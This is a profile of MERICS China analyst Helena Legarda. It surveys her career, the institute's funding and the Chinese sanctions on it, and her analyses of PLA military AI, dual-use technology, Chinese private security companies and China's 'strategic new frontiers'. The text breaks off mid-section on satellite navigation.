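# Helena Legarda: career and views on China's military, emerging technology and European security

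## Career and role at MERICS

Helena Legarda is Head of Program for Foreign Relations at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. She was a lead analyst there until 2025, and many older publications and biographical notes give that title. According to her MERICS staff profile, *Helena Legarda*, she researches China's defense and foreign policies, the domestic forces behind them and their geopolitical effects. Her writing has ranged from the Chinese military's use of artificial intelligence to the German navy's passage through the Taiwan Strait.

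Legarda has a BA in Chinese Studies from the University of Oxford and a Master in Public Policy, with a focus on international and global affairs, from the Harvard Kennedy School of Government. She also studied Chinese at Peking University. Before joining MERICS, she worked in Beijing at the Delegation of the European Union to China, the EU's diplomatic mission, and at China Policy, a research and advisory firm. Her language training matters for her later work, much of which involves reading official Chinese documents closely to see what has changed since the last one.

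Legarda's earliest dated work for MERICS is *China's Emergence as a Global Security Actor* (July 2017), which she wrote with Mikko Huotari, Gaspers and two others. The paper argued that China's arrival as a military and security power affects core European interests, and proposed strategies for Europe. Huotari, the first-named author, is now the institute's executive director.

The order of her titles since then is clearer than their dates. MERICS introduced her as an analyst in the February 2020 interview *Will China be a driver of “Westlessness”?* and as a senior analyst in an October 2021 podcast. According to an undated China Observers author note, *Helena Legarda*, she was research coordinator on the Foreign Relations team and led the China Security Project, a joint venture with a London institute. She was a lead analyst by the time the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in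 Washington, interviewed her for a study that uses figures from 2022.

Legarda became head of program in the second half of 2025. MERICS's *US-China* page still listed her as a lead analyst alongside articles from July 2025, but the institute's *Indo-Pacific* page listed her as Head of Program by the last months of the year. Abigaël Vasselier, a former deputy head of the China division in the EU's diplomatic service, had taken charge of the team in summer 2023, as Table.Media's *Abigaël Vasselier* (2023) reported. In 2026, MERICS's *Experts* list includes Legarda among five heads of program, two of whom are co-leads.

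### MERICS and its funding

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and remains its only shareholder. The institute has about thirty staff, some twenty of them researchers, which is large for a think tank that works on a single country. Stiftung Mercator's *Ursula Noack becomes CFO at MERICS* describes it as Europe's largest research institute devoted to contemporary China.

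According to *Transparency*, MERICS's account of its income, the institute's 2024 budget was just under 4 million euros. Stiftung Mercator provided 52.6 percent of the funding and has promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. The German government decided in 2024 to add 500,000 euros a year. The governments of France and Japan support the research through what MERICS calls a strategic partnership. Several German ministries, the German Chancellery, the European Commission and two British government departments helped pay for projects and publications. 56 organizations and companies, 24 of them private, paid a total of about 240,000 euros in membership fees.

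Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, has funded some of Legarda's work through a project called "Dealing with a Resurgent China". CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists a 2025 policy brief from the project by Legarda and her MERICS colleague Claus Soong on how China approaches postwar reconstruction and what Ukraine should expect. The project also supported a podcast episode about her report on the Arctic, outer space and other "strategic new frontiers".

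The governments that Legarda advises also pay part of the institute's costs. MERICS advises the German parliament and government, and a senior official of the German Foreign Office sits on its advisory board. Under the rules in its *Governance*, however, the institute refuses money from anyone who seeks to control the direction or findings of its research, keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby on specific legislation. These are the institute's own assurances, but its sources of income support them to a degree, since more than half the money comes from a private foundation. Legarda's arguments, and how well they have held up, are better evidence of her independence than the institute's accounts.

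### China's sanctions of March 2021

On March 22, 2021, the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on China over abuses in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. China retaliated the same day, as DW's *China sanctions EU officials over Uyghur row* (2021) reported. It sanctioned ten people and four institutions in Europe, including MERICS. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dismissed the European case as "nothing but lies and disinformation" and called the EU's move a gross interference in China's internal affairs.

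The measures barred the ten individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted associated companies and institutions from doing business in China, according to ABC 17 News' *Could China’s aggressive Xinjiang sanctions counter-punch risk alienating the European Union?*. MERICS (2021) regretted the decision, rejected the allegations and promised to continue with fact-based analysis and with exchanges "even in difficult times". In SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), directors of other European research institutes jointly objected that China had targeted not only officials and politicians but also academics and institutes central to European research on China.

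Beijing later seems to have reconsidered its sanctions on MERICS in particular. Lo reported in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* that an unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador had met the institute and apparently discussed rolling back the sanctions. The visit coincided with the EU's agreement to extend its own sanctions, and it produced no result. In April 2025, China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, which the Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* (2025) presented as the result of talks that had begun the previous autumn. MERICS was still under sanctions on May 1, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

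The institute has kept some contact with Chinese scholars since the listing. The EU-funded project's publications include a 2025 MERICS forum on European and Chinese views of the relationship, with Cui Hongjian and Jin Ling among the Chinese contributors. Legarda has done much of her work on China's security policy at an institute that the Chinese government has sanctioned. Chinese officials can cite the sanctions to dismiss her findings, though the sanctions have no bearing on whether the findings are right.

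### The China Security Project and the main collaborators

Legarda led the China Security Project for MERICS, which ran it with the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute best known for *The Military Balance*, its annual survey of the world's armed forces. The Lowy Institute's *Meia Nouwens* lists Nouwens as the project's joint lead, responsible at IISS for analyzing Chinese defense policy and assessing China's military reach abroad. Nouwens also contributes to the China assessments in *The Military Balance*. Like Legarda, she worked at an EU mission in the region before joining a think tank. She was with the EU's diplomatic service in Taipei, according to MERICS's *Meia Nouwens*.

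Nouwens is Legarda's most important co-author on the Chinese military. Together they wrote a 2018 study of China's pursuit of advanced technology with military uses, and "Guardians of the Belt and Road", a report on the Chinese security companies that protect projects abroad. Their report *China's rise as a global security actor* examines what that rise means for NATO. It responded to the London Declaration of December 2019, in which NATO's leaders recognized for the first time that China's growing influence presented "both opportunities and challenges" for the alliance. According to MERICS's summary of the report, Legarda and Nouwens hold that the allies have already agreed to face China through NATO, but that it is uncertain how quickly they can agree on the means.

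Alongside the joint studies, Legarda wrote a regular tracker of China's security activity, which meant returning to the same questions every few months. The issue for the second half of 2019 was titled *MERICS China Global Security Tracker*. By October 2021 she was lead author of the *China Security and Risk Tracker*, according to the MERICS China Podcast episode *Helena Legarda on the EU security in the Indo-Pacific*.

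Katja Drinhausen, who heads the institute's program on Chinese politics and society, has worked with Legarda on the tracker. They and four others wrote a July 2024 issue on tensions in the South China Sea and the risks for Europe. Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), in *MERICS China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2025*, analyzed China's first white paper on national security, which Beijing had released that May. They found that its overarching theme was China as a beacon of stability in a world at a crossroads, and that the leadership judged the country's own security situation to be stable. Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese leadership treats threats at home and abroad as one problem, so analyzing the white paper requires somebody who follows domestic politics as well as somebody who follows the military. The two also discussed the paper in the MERICS China Podcast episode *China’s National Security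 White Paper, with Katja Drinhausen und Helena Legarda*.

### Public role

Legarda's audience outside the institute is mostly officials, diplomats and other analysts. In February 2020, she and Nouwens spoke about whether China would join arms-control agreements at a side event of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defense ministers and security officials. The German Foreign Office's director of policy planning responded.

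In the interview that MERICS published beforehand, Legarda explained arms control and Chinese arms exports to a general audience. A treaty between the United States and Russia limiting intermediate-range missiles had just collapsed, and the American and German governments wanted China to join whatever replaced it. Legarda expected "an uphill battle" because Beijing was reluctant to be fully open about its arsenal, gave missiles an important role in its strategy, and held that the United States and Russia should cut their own stocks first. She thought smaller steps could still lower the risk of an arms race. She declined to say exactly where China ranked among arms exporters because its defense companies publish so little about their sales, but she was confident that it had gone from a net importer of weapons to a net exporter. She added that Chinese weapons, though sometimes less advanced,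 tend to be cheaper than Russian and especially American ones.

Legarda has commented on Indo-Pacific news in the press and on podcasts. In November 2022 the German news site Zeit Online published her article on how far China would go in the South China Sea, a subject she discussed again on the MERICS podcast in August 2024. A comment on the German navy in the Taiwan Strait followed that September. In July 2025 she argued in another comment that China's way of handling Donald Trump was working, at least for the moment. The host of *Exploring strategic new frontiers, with Helena Legarda*, the podcast on the new frontiers report, introduced her by her current title.

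She also speaks at conferences in southern and southeastern Europe. The 2BS Forum, a security conference that the Atlantic Council of Montenegro has organized since 2011, has listed her as a speaker. In April 2026 she was on the program of the Delphi Economic Forum in Greece. Her session was a half-hour, invitation-only discussion of how far Mediterranean Europe is from China and the Indo-Pacific, according to the forum's *Helena Legarda*.

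Other researchers use Legarda as a source. The Jamestown Foundation's *An Anatomy of the Chinese Private Security Contracting Industry* draws on interviews with three people: Legarda, a retired American general and Alessandro Arduino, whom the study calls arguably the best-informed Western expert on Chinese security companies. Her inclusion is decent evidence of her standing in a field where only a handful of people outside China have studied the companies in any detail.

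### Terms used in her work

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including its navy and air force. It answers to the Communist Party under the principle that "the Party controls the gun". According to the Jamestown Foundation, this principle is also why China denies firearms to its private security companies, keeping organized force in the hands of the state.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A satellite that photographs crops can also photograph airfields, and software that detects pedestrians for a driverless car can be retrained to detect vehicles for a drone. The term describes what a product can do, regardless of who makes it or what they intended.

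Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy to join civilian and military research and industry, so that the PLA can use what companies and universities develop and civilian industry can benefit from military research. Legarda's earlier publications call it civil-military integration. In the Munich interview, she said that the policy, along with a rising defense budget and the industrial plan Made in China 2025, had clearly contributed to the PLA's modernization, citing the first aircraft carrier built in China, stealth drones and the J-20 fighter. She also said that the PLA still faced big obstacles to its 2049 goal of becoming a military that can fight and win wars.

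Under the policy, a sensor or piece of software that a European company sells to a civilian customer in China may end up with the PLA, even if the customer did not intend this when it placed the order.

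## Chinese military AI and dual-use technology

In *Emerging technology dominance*, Nouwens and Legarda (2018) described how civilian technology reaches the PLA and what that means for Europe. Their main claim was that China's one-party system can coordinate government, industry and universities to pursue a technological goal, which Europe and the United States find much harder. By their account, China was already catching up with Europe or overtaking it in most of the fields they examined. They argued that Chinese dominance of those fields would substantially change the global strategic balance.

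### From party targets to the PLA

The process starts with the party choosing priority industries. National and local governments then write plans for them, which often set a market share that Chinese firms should reach by a certain year. Made in China 2025 covered ten sectors, from aerospace to farm machinery. In industrial robotics, the goal was for Chinese products to hold 50 percent of the home market by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

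The state funds the effort and protects the companies that carry it out. Nouwens and Legarda cite a US congressional commission's estimate that Beijing had announced 1.7 trillion yuan (about 250 billion dollars) since 2014 for strategic industries and for buying foreign technology. Cities and provinces added their own subsidies. State banks and investment funds gave favored companies such as Baidu and Tencent easy terms. Procurement rules, technical standards and data laws made it hard for foreign firms to compete without a Chinese partner.

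The results reach the PLA through military-civil fusion. In 2017 the party set up a central commission to oversee the policy. The Strategic Support Force, which then ran the PLA's space and cyber operations, signed agreements with universities and software companies. CETC, a state-owned defense electronics group, flew a record-breaking swarm of fixed-wing drones that it had bought from a private manufacturer. Guangdong Hongda Blasting, a private company that made basic ordnance, exhibited a supersonic cruise missile. Nouwens and Legarda acknowledge that state companies still dominated defense work and were still hard to get to cooperate with private firms.

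Chinese industry looks abroad for what it lacks. Chinese companies buy foreign firms or form joint ventures with them, research institutes recruit foreign scientists, and hackers steal designs. Ordinary trade also supplies technology that the military can use. German diesel engines for civilian ships, which Chinese factories make under license, reportedly power the PLA Navy's Song-class submarines. According to Nouwens and Legarda, China had come to see Europe as something like a "technology piggybank".

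Nouwens and Legarda followed this process through six fields: space, cyber, quantum technology, AI, automated systems and robotics. China's position varied among them. It was already a leading exporter of armed drones, with 68 sold between 2008 and 2017, compared with 62 American Reapers and Predators. In space, satellites that Beijing described as civilian were reportedly taking pictures for the PLA. In robotics, China had a patrol robot that could recognize faces and give people electric shocks. They thought the extent of China's progress in cyber operations was unclear, partly because it is hard to establish who is behind an attack.

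### The AI chapter

China's State Council published its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. That December, the industry ministry published an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that covered products such as networked vehicles and medical image analysis, as well as the sensors and chips they need. The government also named a "national team" of AI companies and assigned Baidu to build an open platform for self-driving vehicles. According to Nouwens and Legarda, China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and to be a global leader by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion yuan, or about 1.6 trillion dollars.

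They thought China was well placed to get there. Chinese companies had received 48 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, and China's AI industry had attracted 60 percent of global AI funding between 2013 and 2018. The nearest reference for either figure is an article in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Even if both figures are right, they describe a 2010s investment boom and don't show who leads now.

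Nouwens and Legarda also expected China to benefit from its supply of data, which they called a "goldmine". They compared 1.4 billion mobile phone users in China with 427 million in the United States. The American figure is larger than the country's population, so it must be a count of subscriptions, not people. A bigger problem with their argument is that records of what people buy and watch are of little use for military tasks such as recognizing submarines.

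They expected the PLA to use AI in armed drones and drone swarms, missiles that need no guidance after launch, cyberattacks, monitoring and early warning. The PLA also wanted AI for "system-of-systems" warfare. The idea is that each side fights as a network of sensors, command posts, communications and weapons, and wins by disrupting or paralyzing the other's network. Two Chinese writers they quote predicted that "brain supremacy", the ability to interfere with an enemy's thinking, would replace control of land, sea and air as the aim of war.

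Almost all of this was still a plan in 2018. The chapter is good evidence of what the PLA wanted from AI, but it names no AI weapon that the PLA had in service. A limited web search found no later remarks by Legarda on military AI, autonomous weapons or the US–China AI talks of autumn 2026, though some may exist.

### Dynex, Kuka and the quantum satellite

In 2008 a Chinese railway company, Zhuzhou CRRC Times Electric, bought Dynex Semiconductor in Britain. Dynex made high-power semiconductors, which switch large electric currents. Electric trains need them to control their motors, and aircraft carriers need them for electromagnetic catapults. Such a catapult is in effect a powerful electric motor laid out in a straight line, and it must deliver a large, precisely controlled burst of energy in the few seconds it takes to launch a plane. Nouwens and Legarda cite a report that Dynex's semiconductors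 were fundamental to developing the catapults for the PLA Navy's new carrier.

The purchase happened, but its link to the catapults is much less certain. The paper's source is one 2018 story in The Times, whose headline was about whether China had used British technology to build a railgun, not a catapult. The paper does not explain how the components or the know-how got from the railway company to the navy's engineers. China has since launched the Fujian, a carrier with electromagnetic catapults, but that does not establish where the semiconductors came from. The case does show why governments find such deals hard to judge, since an official who looked at this one in 2008 would have seen a train company buying a supplier.

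The Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea bought Kuka, a German robot maker, in 2016. Nouwens and Legarda report no military use of Kuka's robots. The sale mattered mainly because it alarmed the German government, which tightened its takeover rules and in August 2018 blocked a Chinese purchase of Leifeld, a maker of machines for the aerospace industry.

The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first proposed a quantum satellite to the European Space Agency, which took so long that his team turned to a Chinese group under Pan Jianwei, whose doctorate Zeilinger had supervised. China launched the satellite in 2016. Nouwens and Legarda call this a clear case of cooperation that produced a system for the PLA, but they write elsewhere that quantum technology had not yet reached military operations. The case is a stronger example of Europe being slow to fund its own scientists.

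Nouwens and Legarda qualified their argument. They wrote that some of the technologies might prove too expensive or immature for the PLA to use widely in the short to medium term, and that the effect on Europe would be limited at first. They doubted whether most quantum technologies would ever change warfare as much as people assumed. They also wrote that the matter was "neither a technological race nor a zero-sum game". That fits poorly with a title about dominance and repeated talk of leapfrogging, but their practical concern was that Europe should not copy China's methods or give up joint research where no security interest was at stake.

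### Intelligentized warfare in practice

The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives it modern weapons. Informatization connects those weapons and digitizes what their sensors collect. Intelligentization adds AI to sort the information, speed up decisions and automate some weapons, and is expected to lead to what is called intelligentized warfare. Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization in a 2017 speech, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, describes intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities and ties it to the PLA's ambition to match or exceed the American military by mid-century.

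The leadership's order is therefore clear. It is harder to tell whether the PLA has gained usable systems as a result, but its procurement lists and research journals offer clues.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which are public notices inviting companies to bid for PLA work. The three CSET researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of procurement documents. They then used a model to translate the requests, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

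The PLA asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, work out the orbits of satellites, combine satellite images and video of ground targets, and make and detect deepfakes. In one notice, it sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. In others, it sought decision aids, which help commanders interpret events and choose a response. Probasco and colleagues think these may appeal to the PLA partly because it distrusts the judgment of its own officers. These requests are close to the list that Nouwens and Legarda drew up in 2018, so they had understood the PLA's intentions well.

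The way the PLA buys AI fits less neatly with the highly organized, top-down process they described. Most of the notices involve small budgets and deadlines that are often only three to six months away. They look more like many cheap trials, a lot of which the PLA probably expects to fail. The notices are also only requests, and Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether the bids led to anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. Their collection leaves out classified purchases, and the notices are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

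Contract awards are better evidence on military-civil fusion because they record who got the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 awards for AI-related work from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organizations, of which 338 won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead and receive most of the money, but fusion has brought new companies into military work. The defense news site Army Recognition reported that 764 contracts went to "nontraditional vendors", and Defense One (2025) describes small firms among them that were mostly founded after 2010 and report no state ownership.

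The PLA still wants foreign technology. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models that Chinese companies had trained on American hardware. This supports the last step in Nouwens and Legarda's argument, though for chips the most important supplier is the United States, not Europe.

Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, including work from 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most of the PLA research they reviewed concerns the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA authors want AI to shorten those steps, to combine information from land, sea, air and space, and to let groups of drones divide tasks among themselves. A smaller share covers supplies, transport and repairs.

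The PLA seems to have made the most progress with AI in logistics. Wang and colleagues found reports from PLA units in several regions that were using AI to manage supplies and warehouses. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperation among autonomous machines. Yet they also cite a January 2026 program on Chinese state television about tests at a military university, where one operator could control more than 200 drones. Asia Society (2025) reported that troops in a joint exercise had used drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Swarms have evidently been tested in practice, but a television program and an exercise against simulated targets are weak evidence of how they would perform under jamming or enemy fire.

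PLA authors complain fairly openly of too little data and of officers who do not understand AI well enough, and they worry that AI systems will give an enemy new things to attack. The data shortage weakens one of Nouwens and Legarda's reasons for expecting China to succeed, which is the data from its billion phone users. The PLA lacks real-world data on underwater targets and complex air combat, which phone users cannot supply. Its researchers propose to fill the gap with simulated data and with algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

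Journals have their own limits as evidence. Wang and colleagues found some of their 16 by following leads from one to the next, and they sometimes had only an abstract. PLA researchers may also keep sensitive work for classified or internal publications. That could explain why the articles have so little on the risk that AI might escalate a conflict, although the authors may not be interested in it.

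Central control has not prevented reorganization, either. Nouwens and Legarda described the Strategic Support Force as central to the PLA's space and cyber work. Beijing dissolved it in April 2024, less than nine years after establishing it, and created an Information Support Force to run the military's network systems.

Their contrast with the West has also weakened. They cited Google as an example of Western resistance to military work, since it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret images and video, after employees and the public objected. But the American military has a Maven Smart System, which Probasco and colleagues list among the world's AI decision aids. Google has since loosened its restrictions on military AI, and a PLA social media account responded angrily to the change in February 2025.

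On this evidence, direction from the top has given the PLA much research, a wider choice of suppliers and many trials. It has not yet visibly produced dependable AI for combat decisions, although outsiders would probably not know yet if it had.

### Did China reach its 2025 goal?

The State Council's plan called for major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025 and for some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level. Nouwens and Legarda gave a more ambitious goal, taken from an Australian news report, of overtaking the West in AI by 2025. China did not meet that goal.

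China has arguably met the narrower target, at least in applications. In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues described it as a leader in facial recognition, competitive with the United States in language models and at the forefront of robotics. They also found that it trailed the United States in the most advanced models, and the American lead lasted through the year. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked two American models highest, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

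Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

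Having good models that it can run itself may matter more to the PLA than having the top-ranked ones. It has already requested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in building models does not mean its armed forces will put AI to use faster than the PLA.

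## China's security presence abroad

Legarda has argued since 2018 that China extends its security reach abroad through companies and projects that look civilian. She first made this argument about private security companies, and in 2025 she made a similar one about Chinese research stations and satellites.

### Private security companies

China legalized private security companies in 2009 and had about 5,000 by 2017. In *Guardians of the Belt and Road*, Legarda and Nouwens (2018) explain that some went abroad because the market at home was crowded and Chinese companies were sending workers to unstable countries such as Iraq, Pakistan and Sudan. Some of these workers were sent under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. By 2016, 847,000 Chinese nationals were working for more than 16,000 companies around the world.

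Beijing needed to protect these people but did not want to send the PLA. Sending troops would have gone against its policy of non-interference and alarmed its neighbors, and the PLA had no recent combat experience. Host countries provided most of the protection, but Chinese firms often distrusted local forces. Chinese guards spoke the firms' language and were cheap. Contractors estimated that a team of twelve might cost as much as one British or American guard. A 2010 government rule also required firms to give employees security training before sending them abroad, which created demand for training that the security companies could sell.

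Few Chinese security companies operated abroad. Legarda and Nouwens, relying on Chinese state media, put the number at about 20, with 3,200 staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives higher figures for 2018, with more than 8,200 registered companies and more than 30 operating abroad. On either count, that was well under 1 percent of the industry.

China's 2009 regulation on private security companies covers only their work inside the country. A company that offers armed guards in China must be at least 51 percent state-owned, but a company working overseas needs no Chinese license. Legarda and Nouwens found no Chinese law against carrying guns abroad, though companies told clients and reporters that their staff were unarmed. Some attributed this to government pressure and others to their contracts. International rules on such companies are voluntary.

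The limits on Chinese security companies abroad depend on the host country's law. Pakistan barred foreign security companies in 2012, so Chinese ones work there through local partners. Sudan had no clear rules, and in 2012 about a dozen armed Chinese contractors helped its army free 29 kidnapped workers.

In July 2016, fighting broke out in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, where the Chinese security company DeWe was protecting oil workers. DeWe's staff were unarmed and discovered during the shooting that their building could not stop bullets. They eventually evacuated about 330 people to Kenya without casualties. Legarda and Nouwens worried that the next incident would end worse. They thought an inexperienced company might cause a political crisis for Beijing, which could be liable under international law for contractors acting on its behalf. They also expected such companies to give Beijing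 more influence over host governments, and possibly to add to instability in regions that matter to Europe.

Later research suggests that the industry has grown less than Legarda and Nouwens expected. Sukhankin's *Chinese PSCs* (2023) found that the companies played a marginal role in protecting Chinese interests, though that role would probably grow over the next decade. Legarda and Nouwens had predicted more business in Pakistan. By 2023, according to Sukhankin, the Pakistani government had dismissed Chinese requests to deploy guards there, because agreeing would have looked like giving up some of its sovereignty. The pandemic also hurt the industry. In *Chinese Private Security Companies*, published by War on the Rocks, Alessandro Arduino describes mergers, hostile takeovers and bankruptcies among hundreds of firms. DeWe now belongs to Frontier Services Group, a Hong Kong company. Erik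 Prince, the founder of the American military contractor Blackwater, helped set up Frontier but has since left.

Arduino also explains why China has built nothing like the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. The party insists on controlling armed force, and Wagner's mutiny against Moscow in June 2023 made the Russian model look dangerous. Reid, in *Contractors and Contiguity*, likewise finds no Chinese equivalent of the Western and Russian military companies.

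Goktug Caliskan takes the same view in allAfrica's *Why China Won't Build Its Own Wagner in Africa* (2026), even though Chinese workers there face growing danger. They made up 38 of the 89 foreigners abducted in high-profile cases across Africa in 2025, and in May 2026 the Chinese embassy in Mali told Chinese citizens to leave several mining districts. Caliskan argues that protecting dozens of mines would take patrols, intelligence and a force that could chase attackers. Local commanders could then pull China into Mali's war before leaders in Beijing had decided to enter it.

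Little of this directly contradicts Legarda and Nouwens. They never equated the Chinese companies with Wagner, and they described most of the overseas work as consulting. Their claim that the companies are "quasi-governmental" is weaker. It rests partly on how many former PLA soldiers the companies employ, and Legarda and Nouwens acknowledge that Western security companies hire veterans too.

Later evidence has supported their warning about the law. After the mutiny, Arduino still described a legal vacuum abroad, where semi-legal companies operated without a proper license at home. Zheng reports in *China turns to unregulated private security firms to protect interests along Mekong* that Chinese nationals owned 24 of the 49 foreign security companies that the American nonprofit C4ADS counted in Cambodia and Myanmar. A former Macau gang boss had set up one of them. Myanmar's junta passed a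 law in February 2025 that lets Chinese companies guard Chinese projects, but RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, judges that they lack the expertise to fully protect China's interests there.

### Comprehensive national security

Protecting overseas interests is one of 20 areas in comprehensive national security, a doctrine Xi Jinping introduced in 2014. Officials at every level have to study the doctrine, which directs them to look for new dangers as well as respond to existing ones. In *China's new international paradigm* (2021), Legarda described the doctrine as the core of a centralized system through which the party wanted more control over its surroundings at home and abroad.

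Legarda and Drinhausen compared the 2025 white paper's list of security areas with earlier versions. Political security, meaning the party's hold on power, still came first. Since 2022 the leadership had added financial, food, data and AI security. It had also moved overseas interests up a few places from the end of the list. Legarda and Drinhausen think this most likely reflects worry about the international environment and a need for opportunities abroad.

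The text supports the priorities suggested by the order of the list, which is weak evidence on its own. It describes failure to develop as the biggest threat to China's security and treats "development interests" as something to defend alongside sovereignty. On that view, a foreign tariff or export ban is a security matter, and Beijing can justify a harsher response.

Legarda and Drinhausen predicted that China would pass more laws with effects beyond its borders and become less willing to compromise. The first prediction has come true. *China's Emergence as a Volumetric State* (2026), a paper from the Berlin institute SWP, lists Chinese regulations from 2026 on supply-chain security and on countering other countries' extraterritorial measures. In MERICS's *China is "securitizing" its economy*, Legarda describes new rules of this kind as part of China's "ongoing bid to boost its own long-arm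 jurisdiction", a phrase Chinese officials use when they complain about American sanctions.

The doctrine is broad enough to justify almost any policy, so it is less useful for predicting a particular one. The list of frontiers Beijing has drawn up under the doctrine is more specific.

### The strategic new frontiers

*The Arctic, outer space and influence-building* (Legarda, 2025) examines outer space, cyberspace, the polar regions and the deep sea, which Chinese strategists group together. The idea took shape in the Chinese military by the early 2010s. Party thinkers had concluded that such new domains would decide any conflict with the West, because technology could matter more there and a weaker side could get around a stronger side's advantages. By 2022 the four domains were part of China's concept of comprehensive national security.

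Legarda sorts China's interests in these places into four groups. Its economic interests are resources and trade routes. China also wants to gain scientific knowledge and technology from working there, and to help write the rules for these places. Its security interest is in having enough of a military or other official presence to compete with the West and defend what it has there.

China is already a leading power in space and cyberspace. It is still catching up in the deep sea, though its navy has 52 attack submarines. It has no territory in the polar regions and needs partners there, but it has launched three icebreakers since 2019.

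Chinese leaders present all this to foreign audiences as cooperation. In Geneva in 2017, Xi called for "new frontiers for cooperation rather than a wrestling ground for competition". Legarda contrasts this with what she calls internal writings, above all the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. The textbook says that great powers gain a military presence at the poles mainly through "military-civilian mixing", and that China should use military forces to support polar research. It also warns that without control of space, control of the air, sea and land will "fall like dominoes".

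The contrast is real, but "internal" is a little strong, because an American air force institute has published a translation of the textbook. Legarda also quotes China's 2015 defense white paper, available in English on a government website, in which the government called some of these domains "new commanding heights of strategic competition". Beijing has been fairly open about its military interest when writing about defense, but leaves it out of its diplomatic statements.

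### AI as a possible frontier

Legarda writes that China's foreign ministry suggested adding AI to the strategic new frontiers in 2023. The ministry's *Proposal of the People's Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023) lists AI alongside the deep sea, polar regions, outer space and cyberspace. The ministry calls these "new frontiers of global governance", but never describes them as strategic or mentions a military aim. It asks for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", with the United Nations as the main channel for making rules and a larger say for developing countries.

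The document therefore supports only the claim that the ministry sees AI as needing international rules, which is narrower than Legarda's claim. The missing word may not mean much, since she would expect cooperative language in a diplomatic proposal.

In October 2025, the month of Legarda's report, the party's proposal for the next five-year plan called for stronger national security capacities in a list of emerging domains, according to SWP. The list included the four original frontiers as well as AI, data, biology, nuclear energy and low-altitude airspace. This fits Legarda's prediction that more frontiers would follow as Beijing treated more areas of policy as security matters.

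Official usage has not settled, though. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, names the original four as "new domains" and discusses AI in a separate sentence.

### What dual-use evidence shows

Legarda's main claim about the frontiers, as she puts it in her key findings, is that work on military advantages "always" accompanies China's civilian activities. Her evidence supports the weaker version she gives later, that "many or most" of the activities have strong dual-use implications.

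China's Yaogan earth-observation satellites serve mainly military purposes, and its BeiDou navigation satellites help the PLA aim and time its missiles. The purpose of the Shijian satellites is harder to determine from their hardware alone. Some appear to have robotic arms, which could be used to repair or remove dead satellites, but also to disable another country's working satellite.

The Arctic evidence is more ambiguous. On 13 expeditions, Chinese researchers have surveyed the ocean and modeled how sound travels through it. Submarine crews need such models because differences in temperature and salt content bend sound, which affects how far away they can detect other submarines or be detected. But oceanographers also study these conditions for reasons unrelated to submarines. Legarda cites the US Defense Department for reports that the expeditions tested underwater drones and aircraft.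 The concerns she mentions about Chinese stations in Iceland and on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago, came from a US congressional committee. Both bodies may well be right, but they are not neutral, since they belong to the government of a rival of China.

Dual-use potential alone shows little about intent, because most countries' polar research also has potential military uses. The case against China is stronger because a PLA textbook recommends mixing military and civilian work, and because military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain research results. Together these make military use likely, but they do not show that any given station has served the PLA. Legarda names no military operation that used data from a particular Arctic station.

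A government deciding whether to host a Chinese antenna may not need that proof, because the antenna will still be there if China's intentions change. Sweden faced this problem at Kiruna, in its far north, where a Chinese satellite ground station opened in 2016. The station stopped operating in 2020 over security concerns.

### Galileo and BeiDou

Satellite navigation is a good test of Legarda's argument because civilian and military users need the same technology. Receivers in phones and missiles both work out their position by comparing time signals from several satellites.

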